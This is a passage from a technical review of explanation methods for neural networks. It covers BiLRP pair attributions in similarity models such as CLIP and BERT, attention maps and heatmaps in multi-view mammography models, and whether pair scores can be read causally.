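Two heatmaps would very likely have exposed this. Kauffmann and colleagues also made ordinary LRP heatmaps of the finished detector, which highlighted annotations as well. These heatmaps accounted for the false alarms better than the pair scores did. They showed that the detector treated marks in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID. The COVID-free GitHub images had different marks from the hospital ones, so the detector often misclassified them. The test set had only 25 such images, so the 40% amounts to ten X-rays.

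With BiLRP, researchers could examine PubMedCLIP before anyone had built a detector and without knowing which source an image came from. A pair of heatmaps of the similarity score would have had the same advantage. In *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, Grégoire Montavon points out that BiLRP also shows how pixels interact to make two images appear similar. That matters less when each image has one conspicuous label, because there is little doubt about which parts of the images matched.

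The evidence that such a shortcut does harm is stronger for photographs, because Kauffmann and colleagues altered the images and measured the effect. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of each photograph. When the researchers added a similar logo to every test photograph of a truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and more than half of its errors were other vehicles misclassified as garbage trucks. Removing the five groups of neurons in an early layer that responded most to text restored accuracy on the logo images to 85.0%. Removing twenty groups left accuracy at only 81.2%, with or without the logo.

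In photographs of fish, CLIP matched the faces of people holding the fish, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two models trained on images without captions, matched the people's bodies. Barlow Twins' accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% on photographs with people, reweighted so that a person was no longer a clue to the species. Its accuracy was 81.1% on photographs without people, so relying on people probably hurt it. SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6%, but it was no better on photographs without people (78.4%), so its fall is hard to blame on relying on people.

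One observation in the supplement does need pair scores. An ordinary classifier focused on the trucks but linked parts that don't correspond, such as the wheels of one truck and the roof of another. Heatmaps would have highlighted both trucks, and the model would have looked sound. However, a high γ can produce the same pattern by itself. Kauffmann and colleagues used the default settings of their LRP software, so it's unclear how much of the mismatch comes from the network.

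They attribute these shortcuts mainly to how the models learn, and less to the data. CLIP learns to match images with captions, which makes any text in an image useful. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same image, and a person in the middle is enough to do that. This explanation is plausible, but CLIP was also trained on different images from the other two, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

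*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) highlighted single features to find Clever Hans effects in every model it tested for spotting unusual images. The later claim to be the first to show these effects in unsupervised learning, where models learn without labels, is therefore too broad. The newer result is that they also occur in models that judge similarity.

### Matching tables of numbers

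Pair scores suit a page of astronomical tables much better than an X-ray with one label, because the page has hundreds of digits and nearly all of them could be relevant. Eberle and colleagues wanted to find matching tables in textbooks from the fifteenth to seventeenth centuries, and compared VGG-16 with a network they had designed for the task. Their network first detects single digits, which it learned to do from a few hundred labelled examples. It then combines neighbouring digits into two-digit bigrams and adds up how strongly each of the 100 possible bigrams appears on the page. The similarity of two pages is the dot product of these totals.

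They explained both networks' predictions on two tables with the same content. Their own network linked matching digits, even when they were in different places on the two pages. VGG-16 did not distinguish between different pairs of digits, and part of its score came from the table borders. A heatmap would have revealed VGG-16's use of the borders but not its confusion of digits, since heatmaps for both networks could highlight the numbers and look equally sensible.

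Eberle and colleagues argue that this single pair of tables is enough to show that their network was better. One example is weak evidence for this, especially as their network keeps little except bigram totals and so could hardly have matched borders. But a larger test later supported their conclusion. In *Historical insights at scale*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to 359 textbook editions printed between 1472 and 1650, with about 76,000 pages, roughly 10,000 of which contain tables. The digit detector reached 96% accuracy with only about 2,500 annotations. When the researchers grouped pages that carried the same table, bigrams gave groups that were 90% pure, compared with 78% for single digits and 64% for VGG-16.

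The historical discoveries came from these groupings and from historians reading the pages, not from the pair scores. For example, textbooks of the period divided the Earth into climate zones by the length of the longest day. *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities*, the preprint of the same project, reports that the grouping turned up a rare table with nine zones, besides the ancient version with seven and the modern one with 24. The two extra zones extended the seven-zone scheme north to include Wittenberg. The preprint also reports that the 24-zone table spread mainly in editions that still printed the ancient one. BiLRP was used to check that the similarity scores behind the groups came from the numbers.

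A joint explanation did help to explain one match. Two tables gave the Sun's position in the zodiac for each day of the year, one for the sixteenth century and one for antiquity. The network rated them as similar, and the pair scores for a single bigram showed that the column of positions had shifted by a fixed number of days. Even here, two heatmaps made for that bigram alone would have been enough. BiLRP starts from two heatmaps for each entry of the embedding, and in this network each entry stands for a known bigram. Most networks have no such readable entries, so this alternative is rarely available.

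### Which words make two sentences similar?

Vasileiou and Eberle sorted the pair scores from the same English benchmark by part of speech. They compared ways of turning BERT's output into one embedding per sentence, such as using a summary token or averaging all the tokens. The separator in the table below is a marker that BERT adds at the end of every sentence. The correlations are with human ratings of similarity.

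| Model | Correlation | Most relevant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, summary token | 0.20 | noun–noun, noun–verb, noun–separator |
| BERT, average of tokens | 0.47 | separator–separator, noun–noun, noun–verb |
| SBERT | 0.85 | noun–noun, noun–separator, noun–verb |

In averaged BERT, the match between the two sentences' separators contributed more to the similarity score than any pair of words did. Since every sentence has a separator, this match provides very little information about meaning. A heatmap would show that the separators mattered, but not that the model was matching them with each other.

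Vasileiou and Eberle conclude that a small set of pair types is enough to judge similarity quite well, and describe similarity as a "bag of interactions". However, the worst and best models in the table have the same three leading types, so we can tell little about how good a model is from the types it relies on. The ranking also adds up scores over all pairs, which favours common parts of speech such as nouns.

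The word pairs in these explanations show that models without further training on similarity mostly matched identical words. On biomedical sentences, BERT and SBERT linked "leukemia" with "leukemia" and "cancer" with "cancers". They also linked "tumor" with "cancer" in sentences whose predicted similarity was low. All the models were more accurate on similar sentences than on dissimilar ones. Word matching would explain this, since two sentences can use the same words but state different facts. In everyday sentences, a multilingual version of BERT counted the pairing of "two" with "three" as evidence that the sentences were similar.

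SGPT matched pairs such as "miR-223" (a gene-regulating molecule) with "regulates", and "regulated" with "of". Vasileiou and Eberle take this as a sign that SGPT is better at matching specialised vocabulary. Of the three models they compared, SGPT agreed best with the experts, but "regulated" with "of" doesn't look like a specialist match. SGPT's pair scores are also the least trustworthy of the three, since BiLRP did little better than a random order when applied to SGPT in the ranking test.

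The multilingual model's correlation with human ratings was between 0.25 and 0.36 when the two sentences were in different languages, well below its results within one language. Noun pairs and verb pairs contributed less when an English sentence was compared with a German one than when both were English, which suggests that the model had trouble recognising translations of the same word. A separate heatmap for each sentence might have shown that nouns were less relevant, but not which word pairs had weakened.

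### What CLIP connects to a phrase

Moeller and colleagues used the hand-drawn boxes around objects to see how well CLIP connects phrases with regions, which heatmaps are poor at showing when a caption names several objects. For the words that name an object, they measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside its box. They did this for OpenAI's CLIP and for an open version trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They also trained each model further on images and captions from COCO and from Flickr30k, another collection of everyday photographs. This training did not use the boxes. The table gives the median percentage of relevance inside the box:

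| Model | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, original | 72.3 | 64.4 |
| OpenAI, further trained | 78.0 | 73.4 |
| LAION, original | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| LAION, further trained | 71.1 | 54.6 |

The LAION model improved greatly after extra training on examples like those it was tested on. Before this training, it failed to connect the word "clock" with a clock and gave a surfboard a negative score for the word "surfboard". Afterwards it got both right. Moeller and colleagues infer that CLIP models generalise less well than one would expect from their enormous training sets. They used the same explanation method before and after, so a flaw in the method is unlikely to explain such a large change.

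The results also varied by type of object. In the original LAION model, the average share of relevance inside the box was 92% for sheep but only 7% for snowboards. The share was also high for bears and elephants and low for mobile phones and baseball bats. Part of this gap comes from the measure, because a large box contains more relevance by chance than a small one, and an elephant usually fills more of a photograph than a phone does. The improvement after further training is better evidence because the boxes stayed the same size.

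Pair scores also revealed penalties for mismatches. Moeller and colleagues used images of two different objects, both named in the caption. The words for an object had a positive score with that object in 97.1% of cases and a negative score with the other object in 65.6%. A word that raises the overall score through one region and lowers it through another may look unimportant in a heatmap of the caption, because the two effects cancel.

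To check this against the model's behaviour, they swapped one object in a caption for a plausible wrong one. In 100 hand-made COCO examples, both the similarity score and the pair score for the object fell about 95% of the time. With automatically generated captions, the similarity score fell in 89.1% of cases and the pair score in 74.1%, so the pair score did not always fall when the similarity score did.

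Moeller and colleagues then examined about 200 failures for each of three models, all with less than 20% of the relevance inside the box. They found five types:

- scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms, offices and baseball grounds
- relevance that spilled just over the edge of the box
- objects that were partly hidden
- objects that the model had mistaken for something else
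- difficult or unusual scenes

The first type made up about half of the failures. CLIP may distinguish poorly between things that usually appeared together in its training data, perhaps because captions rarely require the distinction. But these scores belong to a late layer, so some of the relevance outside a box may come from information about the object that had moved to other patches.

### Predicting where people look

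If pair scores connect words with the right objects, they might also match human attention. In a 1999 experiment, Altmann and Kamide tracked where people looked in a scene as they listened to a sentence. After "The boy will eat", people looked at the cake before the sentence mentioned it. After "The boy will move", they also looked at toys and other things he could move.

In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (August 2026), Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó tried to reproduce this on the 18 original scenes, using Integrated Jacobians and four CLIP models. At each point in a sentence, they added up the pair scores of the words so far, dropped the negative ones and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. They then measured how far the share of the target, such as the cake, exceeded the average share of the other objects.

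Before the sentence named the target, the target's lead was on average 0.27 larger after a verb like "eat" than after a verb like "move". This difference was significant in all four models. Once the sentence named the target, the difference shrank to 0.03, much as it did in people. This decrease was significant across the four models together, but in only one of them individually.

The models failed on some scenes. The best model did not predict the baby after "The woman will bathe", perhaps because people also use "bathe" without an object. It also failed to predict the fish after "The chef will slice", because it never recognised the fish.

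Shankar and colleagues reproduced the published pattern but did not test whether the scores match how long people looked at each object, so "predict" overstates the result. They also chose the way of handling negative scores that worked best, and left out a fifth model because it gave the target a negative score as soon as the verb appeared. With only 18 scenes, these choices can make an effect look more reliable than it is.

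CLIP may simply associate "eat" with cake, without anticipating how the sentence will end. The original experiment with people can't rule this out either. When CLIP's text encoder alone compared the sentence with the names of the objects, the trend was weak and not significant (p = 0.081). Adding the image therefore seems to help, though the two measures use different scales.

Another problem is that the scores come from the complete sentence, including the word "cake". Shankar and colleagues consider their method fair because CLIP's text encoder processes each word without using later ones. But an Integrated Jacobians score also depends on how strongly a word affects the final embedding, which is computed from the whole sentence. Naming the cake at the end could therefore change the score for "eat". Giving CLIP only "The boy will eat" and making an ordinary heatmap of the image would avoid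 this problem, and might show the same shift towards the cake without any pair scores.

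## How are models that read paired medical scans explained?

Most of the discoveries described so far came from models that compare two inputs. A diagnostic model that reads two mammograms of a breast instead produces a single cancer score. Each view can contribute to that score alone or together with the other. Researchers usually explain such models with one heatmap per view or a map of attention weights, but neither shows how much a pair of regions contributed to the score.

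### How the models combine two views

In late fusion, a network either averages two single-view predictions or joins the two views' lists of features end to end and passes them to a classifier. The baseline in *Mammography classification with multi-view deep learning techniques* (Manigrasso, Milazzo and colleagues, 2025) turns each view into 256 numbers and averages its CC and MLO predictions. Unlike an average or a linear classifier, a classifier with a hidden layer can make the views interact. For example, suppose a is 1 if the first view shows a spot and 0 otherwise, and b is the same for the second view. A neuron that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 only when both views show a spot.

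Cross-attention lets the views interact earlier. It updates the features hᵢ of region i in the CC view as follows:

h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d)

Here qᵢ is the query of the CC region, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of MLO region j, and d is the number of entries in a query. The formula compares the CC region with every MLO region and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then adds the weighted average of the MLO values to the CC region's features. The network usually updates the MLO regions from the CC regions in the same way, with several attention heads in each direction.

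Models differ in what they treat as a region. Truong Vu and colleagues use candidate lesions, which their network refines in six rounds, each with cross-attention. Manigrasso and colleagues' transformer, MaMVT, uses image patches and links the left breast with the right, as well as the CC view with the MLO view. Ghayouri Pirsoltan and colleagues also start from patches, but they average the attention output over all patches to make one "fusion token" per view, which they insert among that view's other tokens. The fusion token doesn't show which patches matched, but the attention weights used to compute it do.

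A model's last step can be misleading about whether its views interact. Truong Vu and colleagues score a breast by averaging its CC and MLO scores, as in late fusion, but cross-attention has already made each score depend on both images. The average can therefore contain interactions between the views.

### What a position in one view says about the other

A finding's position in the CC view limits where it can appear in the MLO view but does not determine its exact position there. Let x be a lesion's position across the breast, y its height and z its depth behind the nipple. The CC image records x and z but not y. With a suitable choice of signs, an MLO image taken at 45 degrees records z and (x + y)/√2. If x is 2 cm and y could be anything from −4 to 4 cm, the second MLO coordinate could range from −1.4 to 4.2 cm, so the lesion could appear anywhere along a strip of the MLO image almost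 6 cm long. Frontal and lateral chest X-rays pose a similar problem because the only coordinate they share is height.

Real mammograms are less predictable than this, because the machine flattens the breast in a different direction for each view and the soft tissue shifts. Manigrasso and colleagues note that aligning the images point by point may therefore not be feasible. Their graph-based model, AGN4V, divides each breast into regions around landmarks, which it places using the nipple, the breast's outline and, in the MLO view, the chest muscle. It then links CC regions with MLO regions. Links get more weight if they fit the positions of known lesions or join regions that look alike.

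Anatomical checks can therefore rule out some pairs but cannot confirm the rest. A pair score that links two spots at very different depths probably reflects an error in either the model or the explanation. Even when the depths agree, the score could link a lump to an unrelated patch of dense tissue.

### Heatmaps, boxes and view weights

Manigrasso and colleagues explained four models with Grad-CAM. This method multiplies each feature map in a late layer by the average slope of the score for that map, then adds up the results. They made a separate heatmap for each view and compared it with lesions radiologists had outlined. The Dice score in the table measures the overlap between the two, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. AUC is the percentage of cases in which a model gives a patient with cancer a higher score than one without, so 50 is chance.

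| Model | AUC for cancer | Median Dice score, detected cancers | Share of breast highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional baseline | 74.9 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| AGN4V | 74.9 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| MaMVT, version 1 | 79.2 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| MaMVT, version 2 | 80.1 | 0.04 | 0.84 |

The Dice scores count only the strongly highlighted pixels, while the last column also includes weakly highlighted ones. Overlap was poor for every model, and the two most accurate models had the most scattered heatmaps. The comparison used only 59 images, and only 29 for AGN4V.

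Manigrasso and colleagues suggest that the transformers rely more on the overall appearance of the breast, possibly including misleading cues such as differences between manufacturers' machines. They add that the way this type of transformer merges patches may exaggerate the scatter. If Grad-CAM scores a layer after cross-attention, it may also attribute information from the MLO image to a location in the CC heatmap. The heatmap for each view then no longer shows only what that view contributed.

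The heatmaps for AGN4V cover only the MLO images, because the model treats the CC image as an auxiliary view. They cannot show which CC regions influenced the result, even though the model's graph was designed to link the two views.

Truong Vu and colleagues offer the boxes around suspected lesions as an explanation. The model calculates the breast score from the boxes' malignancy scores, which gives the boxes an advantage over a heatmap made afterwards. But a box in one view doesn't show how much the other view contributed to it. In one example, a version without cross-attention between the views missed a finding on the MLO image, while the full model put a tight box around it in both views. The CC image may have helped the full model find it, but the boxes don't show whether it did.

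Gao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Visualizing Radiologic Connections* (January 2026), present "abnormality-awareness maps" for a model trained on several views and the matching radiology reports. They take the maps as evidence that the model captures relationships between images and reports. The model also outlined lesions better than earlier models, with a Dice score of 0.75 against 0.63 on one public dataset. These scores are evidence that the model can find lesions, but they don't establish which regions of the two views it matched or how much those regions affected a diagnosis.

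Some models multiply each view's features by a weight before adding the views together. The weight alone does not measure a view's importance, because a view with a large weight contributes little if its features are small. The Shapley value is a better measure because it depends on how the output changes when a view is removed. Suppose that a model's output in log-odds is −3 with both views hidden, −1 with only the CC view, −2 with only the MLO view and 1.5 with both. Adding the CC view raises the output by 2 if it comes first and by 3.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.75. The value for the MLO view is 1.75.

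The four-run contrast also uses only these four outputs. It equals 1.5 + 1 + 2 − 3 = 1.5, and each Shapley value includes half of it. Anyone who computes Shapley values for two whole views can therefore report their interaction without running the model again.

### The October 2026 risk model

*Explicitly Aligned Multi-View Breast Cancer Risk Prediction from Variable-Length Screening Histories* (Thrun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) goes further than separate heatmaps. Its network estimates five-year breast cancer risk from current and earlier mammograms. For each view, the network runs in parallel self-attention, which relates regions within that view, and cross-attention, which relates that view to the other one.

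Thrun and colleagues drew the model's self-attention and cross-attention over the mammograms of four patients whose tumours clinicians had marked with boxes. They then calculated an Attention Density Ratio, the density of attention inside the tumour box divided by its density over the whole breast. On average, attention was 8–12 times as dense in the tumours as over the whole breast, and the ratio was generally higher for cross-attention than for self-attention. They conclude that the other view helps the model concentrate on corresponding tumour regions.

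Four patients are too few to establish a difference between the two kinds of attention. The ratio can also be high when most of the attention lies outside the tumour box. For example, a box that covers 1% of the breast and receives 10% of the attention has a ratio of 10.

The ratio doesn't test whether the regions correspond, either. Cross-attention produces a weight for every pair of regions, but an overlay on one image shows only one number per region. If every part of the CC image, including the healthy tissue, attended strongly to the tumour in the MLO image, the MLO overlay would still highlight the tumour. To test correspondence, researchers would have to check where attention from the CC tumour goes.

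Thrun and colleagues also removed parts of the network and retrained it. The C-index in the table below is the percentage of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks correctly by risk, so random ranking would score about 50. EMBED is an American dataset and CSAW-CC is a Swedish one. All four versions use one earlier examination.

| Version | EMBED | CSAW-CC |
|---|---|---|
| CC and MLO views, with both kinds of attention | 81.4 | 74.4 |
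| Same view fed into both branches | 77.4 | 72.2 |
| One view and one branch | 70.8 | 73.3 |
| Both views, no attention block | 72.8 | 69.5 |

The complete version does best on both datasets, but this doesn't show that the gain comes from matching regions across views. The second and third versions both use only one view, yet they differ by 6.6 points on EMBED, so the network's structure affects the results independently of the information it receives. The last version lacks both kinds of attention, and no test removes only cross-attention while keeping both views.

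### Why an attention map is not an attribution

An attribution divides the output into contributions, whereas an attention weight describes one intermediate step in computing it. Suppose a CC region's scaled match scores with two MLO regions are 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first region's value is 0 and the second's is 5, the first contributes nothing despite its larger weight, and the second contributes 0.6.

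Attention weights also don't show whether an MLO region raises or lowers the estimated risk, because that depends on the value vectors and the layers that follow. The weights from each CC region to the MLO regions must add up to 1, even when the CC region has no counterpart in the MLO view.

In Thrun and colleagues' network, several more steps separate attention from the risk estimate:

1. The network adds the outputs of self-attention and cross-attention together, and adds the result to the view's original features.
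2. It normalises the sum and passes it through two further layers, followed by another addition and normalisation.
3. It averages each view's features over the whole image and joins the two lists.
4. A final layer turns the joined list into a risk for each of the next five years.

Any of these steps can strengthen, weaken or reverse a region's effect. The additions also let the original features bypass the attention block, so a tumour could affect the risk estimate without receiving much attention.

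The regions are also hard to interpret, because each one combines features of the current mammogram, features of the earlier one, and the difference between them. Heavy attention to a region could therefore reflect a suspicious shape or a change since the last examination. Attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses about which regions interact, but confirming one requires measuring the model's output.

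### Why BiLRP does not apply to a fusion classifier

BiLRP starts from a dot product, which a fusion classifier lacks. The classifier's output f(a, b) for two views is always a sum of four parts, where r is a reference input:

f(a, b) = f(r, r) + [f(a, r) − f(r, r)] + [f(r, b) − f(r, r)] + [f(a, b) − f(a, r) − f(r, b) + f(r, r)]

The first part is the output with no information, the next two are the effects of each view alone, and the last is the four-run contrast. The numbers from the Shapley example give −3 + 2 + 1 + 1.5 = 1.5. A method that assigned the whole rise of 4.5 to pairs across the views would overstate the interaction between views by 3 points. This error would matter most for cancers that appear in only one view, where the correct explanation may contain no cross-view pairs.

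The effect of a single view can include interactions between two regions of the same image. Truong Vu and colleagues combine the candidate lesions in an image with the formula 1 − Πₖ(1 − pₖ), where pₖ is the probability that candidate k is malignant. Two candidates with probabilities of 0.5 give an image score of 0.75. Either alone gives 0.5 and neither gives 0, so their contrast is 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.25. A matrix that pairs CC regions with MLO regions has no cell for this interaction.

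Cross-attention adds two more difficulties that BiLRP's propagation rule does not cover. Even without softmax, MLO region j adds (qᵢ·kⱼ)vⱼ to CC region i, a product with one factor from the CC view and two from the MLO view. With softmax, each weight also depends on all the other MLO regions. BiLRP's shortcut of running LRP on each input separately fails too, because with cross-attention, relevance that starts in the CC branch flows back into both images.

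### What a pair attribution would need

The general methods described earlier, such as Integrated Hessians and masking regions separately and together, can produce pair scores for a fusion classifier. Truong Vu, Manigrasso, Thrun and their colleagues do not use these methods and offer only boxes, heatmaps or attention maps. A useful pair attribution for such a model would have to include the effects of single regions and interactions within each view, as well as the cross-view pairs.

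It would also have to specify which output the pair scores are for. Thrun and colleagues' model adds a baseline and a non-negative amount for each year, then converts the total to a probability. Before the conversion, each pair's score for five-year risk is the sum of its scores for the baseline and the five yearly amounts. After the conversion, this is no longer true, and some scores may change sign.

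Hiding a region is harder when a model also reads earlier mammograms. If researchers blank out a lump only in the current image, the lump appears to have vanished since the last examination. The model's score would then mix the effect of the lump with the effect of this artificial change. Researchers would need to hide the same tissue in every examination, or state that they are measuring the effect of the change.

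Finally, the scores would need a test with a known answer. Manigrasso and colleagues have already made most of the material for one. To enlarge their training data, they pasted real lesions into healthy mammograms at compatible positions in the CC and MLO views and blended the edges, making 1,112 synthetic cases from 241 real ones. Researchers could paste the same lesion into both views, only the CC view, only the MLO view, or neither. This would give the four versions of a case that the contrast requires, without black patches. They could then check whether a method's pair scores for the lesion add up to the measured interaction.

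### Sixteen heatmap methods on scans with several inputs

Ordinary heatmaps do badly enough on such models that careful testing is worthwhile. In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) tested 16 heatmap methods on two tasks. The first was grading brain tumours from four types of MRI scan, which the network stacks together at its input. The second, on which they tested only 12 of the methods, was detecting a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee, from scans in three planes. This task is closer to mammography because the knee network encodes each plane separately and merges the features later.

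Jin and colleagues removed features in order of importance and compared the fall in performance with the fall when features were removed in random order. In the table, a removal score of 0 means that a heatmap did no better than random. The agreement columns compare each heatmap's importance ranking of the scan types or planes with the ranking from Shapley values, where 1 means perfect agreement and −1 means a reversed order.

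| Method | Removal, brain | Removal, knee | Agreement, brain | Agreement, knee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | −0.04 | 0.57 | −0.44 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.72 | −0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | −0.04 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Gradient × input | 0.16 | −0.05 | 0.64 | −0.35 |

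On the knee task, all 12 methods were about as good as random, and several tended to rank the planes in the wrong order. A good result on the brain task did not predict a good one on the knee task. Jin and colleagues did not test LRP, although they did test its close relative gradient × input. They also left out attention maps, because these are specific to particular network designs.

Flawed heatmaps may not be the only reason for the knee result. For one of the five knee networks, the AUC averaged 0.75 over the course of random removal and 0.70 when removal followed LIME's ranking. The networks' average AUC on complete scans was only 0.79, so removal lowered performance little in either case. This could happen if a tear is visible in several planes, since the network can still use the others after losing one. The planes would then be redundant, as in the OR rule, with negative interactions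 between them. Jin and colleagues had already measured performance for every combination of planes to compute their Shapley values, and could have calculated these interactions from the same measurements.

They also built synthetic brain scans in which the tumour's shape indicated its grade. The shape matched the grade every time in one type of scan and 70% of the time in another. When the two disagreed, the trained network always followed the reliable one, so a correct heatmap should highlight the tumour only in that scan. Guided backpropagation scored highest, at 0.49 out of 1, and SmoothGrad scored 0.03. But guided backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests, so its higher score is only a weak reason to use it.

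In another test, Jin and colleagues checked whether a strange-looking heatmap is a sign of a wrong prediction. They measured how much of each heatmap fell inside the region a doctor would consider relevant, giving more weight to the more important scan types. On the knee task, the results for right and wrong predictions were nearly the same. On the brain task, a method that covers one patch at a time had a median score of 0.55 for right predictions and 0.24 for wrong ones, but the two ranges overlapped too much for a doctor to rely on the difference in a single case.

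### How medical explanations are evaluated

From this work, Jin and colleagues drew up five criteria for a clinical explanation. Doctors should be able to understand it without technical training, and it should fit the way they reason. It should be truthful about the model, its plausibility should help users recognise wrong predictions, and it should be quick to compute. They put truthfulness before plausibility because an explanation chosen only for looking reasonable can make a wrong prediction more convincing. In their tests, computing time ranged from about two seconds for gradient methods to 37 minutes for Shapley value sampling on a brain scan.

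By this standard, the mammography studies have tested the less fundamental property, plausibility, because the Dice scores of Manigrasso and colleagues and the density ratio of Thrun and colleagues both measure agreement with marked lesions. If a network used a label in the corner of the image, a misleading heatmap that highlighted the tumour would score higher than an accurate one that highlighted the label.

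Many medical papers do not evaluate their explanations. Jin, Li and Hamarneh reviewed 102 works on medical imaging in an earlier paper on the brain task, *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022). To evaluate explanations, 35% of the works used computed measures only, 8% asked physicians, 5% did both, and more than half did neither.

Models that combine several kinds of data have received even less attention. In *Orchestrating explainable artificial intelligence for multimodal and longitudinal data in medical imaging* (2024), Pahud de Mortanges, Luo and colleagues found few attempts to explain such models, and most of those were still prototypes. They note that merging the data early makes it hard to tell what each source contributed. Of the 15 software libraries they compared, only Captum explicitly supported explaining different types of data jointly. For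 scans taken at different times, they propose a "delta saliency map", in which colour would show how the disease had changed and opacity how much each area mattered to the diagnosis. In *Beyond the black box* (2026), Ciardiello, D'Angelo and colleagues review explainability in mammography and list evaluation metrics among their topics.

Pahud de Mortanges and colleagues adopt six groups of measures from a software library called Quantus:

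- faithfulness to the model
- robustness to small changes in the input
- localisation of the relevant region
- complexity, or how concentrated the explanation is
- randomisation, as in the tests with random weights
- axiomatic measures, such as whether the scores add up to the output

Researchers usually apply these measures to single features. They would have to adapt the measures for a joint explanation, for example by deleting regions from both views together and comparing the measured interaction with the pair score.

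## Do joint explanations show what causes a prediction?

A statement that two features caused a prediction can mean three different things:

- The input claim: changing these features would change the output.
- The comparison claim: the network reaches its output by comparing these features.
- The disease claim: these features reflect the cause of the disease.

Pair scores can support the input claim well, the comparison claim only in part, and the disease claim not at all.

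### A model that relies on hospital tags

Suppose that a model scores two X-rays of a patient, A and B. Each image may show a lesion and a tag, the small label that a hospital prints on its X-rays. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, the output is:

0.9·(tag in A × tag in B) + 0.1·(lesion in A × lesion in B)

When both tags and both lesions are present, the output is 1. The pair of tags scores 0.9, the pair of lesions scores 0.1, and a tag paired with a lesion scores 0. Splitting each pair score in half gives two heatmaps, with 0.45 for each tag and 0.05 for each lesion.

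Both the pair scores and the heatmaps show the reliance on tags. The heatmaps also nearly determine the pair scores. If the whole output comes from pairs across the two images and no score is negative, the 0.9 assigned to the tag in A is divided among its pairs with the features of B. The pair with the lesion in B can account for at most 0.1 of this, so the pair of tags must score at least 0.8.

For the input claim, pair scores still add information that the heatmaps lack. Another model could add up its features, with 0.45 for each tag and 0.05 for each lesion. It would have the same heatmaps, but all its pair scores would be zero. Erasing the tag from image A alone lowers the first model's output from 1 to 0.1 and the additive model's output only to 0.55, a difference that the pair scores predict.

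Testing whether a network compares the tags requires a different experiment. Suppose that the tags come from two hospitals, North and South, and that both of this patient's images have a North tag. One network adds 0.9 when the two tags match. Another adds 0.9 whenever both images have a tag, whichever hospital it names. Only the first network compares the tags, but erasing them gives the pair a score of 0.9 in both networks. Replacing one North tag with a South tag would distinguish the networks, because only the first network's output would fall. A dual encoder compares its two embeddings, but an entry in an embedding could record "has a tag" or "has a North tag", and one pair score doesn't show which.

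We can't learn anything about the disease from either kind of explanation. The tags might predict it because one hospital treats sicker patients, but that is a fact about the hospitals, not the model. Assigning the 0.9 to the lesions would not show a cause either, since a lesion on an X-ray is an effect of the disease.

### Setting the model's inputs

The best argument for interpreting pair scores causally is that the four-run contrast is an intervention. It sets the model's inputs to chosen values and records the output, so it does not depend on correlations in a dataset.

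*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) distinguishes the real features of an object from the numbers entered into an algorithm. The real features may influence one another in unknown ways, and the property that the model predicts, such as a disease, may cause them. But anyone can set the numbers at will, and the numbers cause the output, so we can measure their effect without a causal theory of the disease.

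This has a practical consequence for methods that remove features and fill the gaps with values from a dataset. Marginal sampling draws the new values without regard to the features that remain. Conditional sampling draws values that usually accompany them. Janzing and colleagues argue for marginal sampling, because it gives the expected output after an intervention:

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

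Here T is the set of fixed features, "do" marks an intervention, and the other features vary as in the data.

In their example, two features are always equal, with both 0 or both 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. When both features are 1, conditional sampling gives the second feature a Shapley value of 0.25, because knowing its value reveals the value of the first. Marginal sampling correctly gives it 0.

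The formula holds for any set T, so the argument extends to pairs. Applying the four-run contrast to the same example gives:

| Sampling | Both fixed | First fixed | Second fixed | Neither fixed | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Conditional sampling makes the features look redundant, as they would be under an OR rule, even though the model never uses one of them. Two views of a breast are strongly correlated, so the same error could easily occur with them. For example, if someone erases a lump from the MLO image and has an image generator fill the gap using the CC image, the generator may redraw the lump.

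*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes the opposite view and counts indirect effects as part of a feature's contribution, because a change in one real feature may cause a change in another. This answers the different question of how the prediction would change if the patient changed. With two X-rays, neither image causes the other, but the patient's body causes both. Removing a lump from the breast would change both images, while editing one image changes only that image.

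### Two views of one body cannot change separately

The main objection is that erasing a lump from the CC image alone creates a pair of images that no breast could have produced. A network trained on real pairs has not been trained on such inputs, so its output for them may not be sensible.

The objection affects pair scores more than it affects the total effect of a lump. The AND, OR and averaging rules discussed earlier differ only when a spot is in just one view, so all the information about the interaction comes from runs that mix an edited view with an intact one. Allowing only changes that could happen in a real body would show the lump's total effect, but not whether the model needs it in both views.

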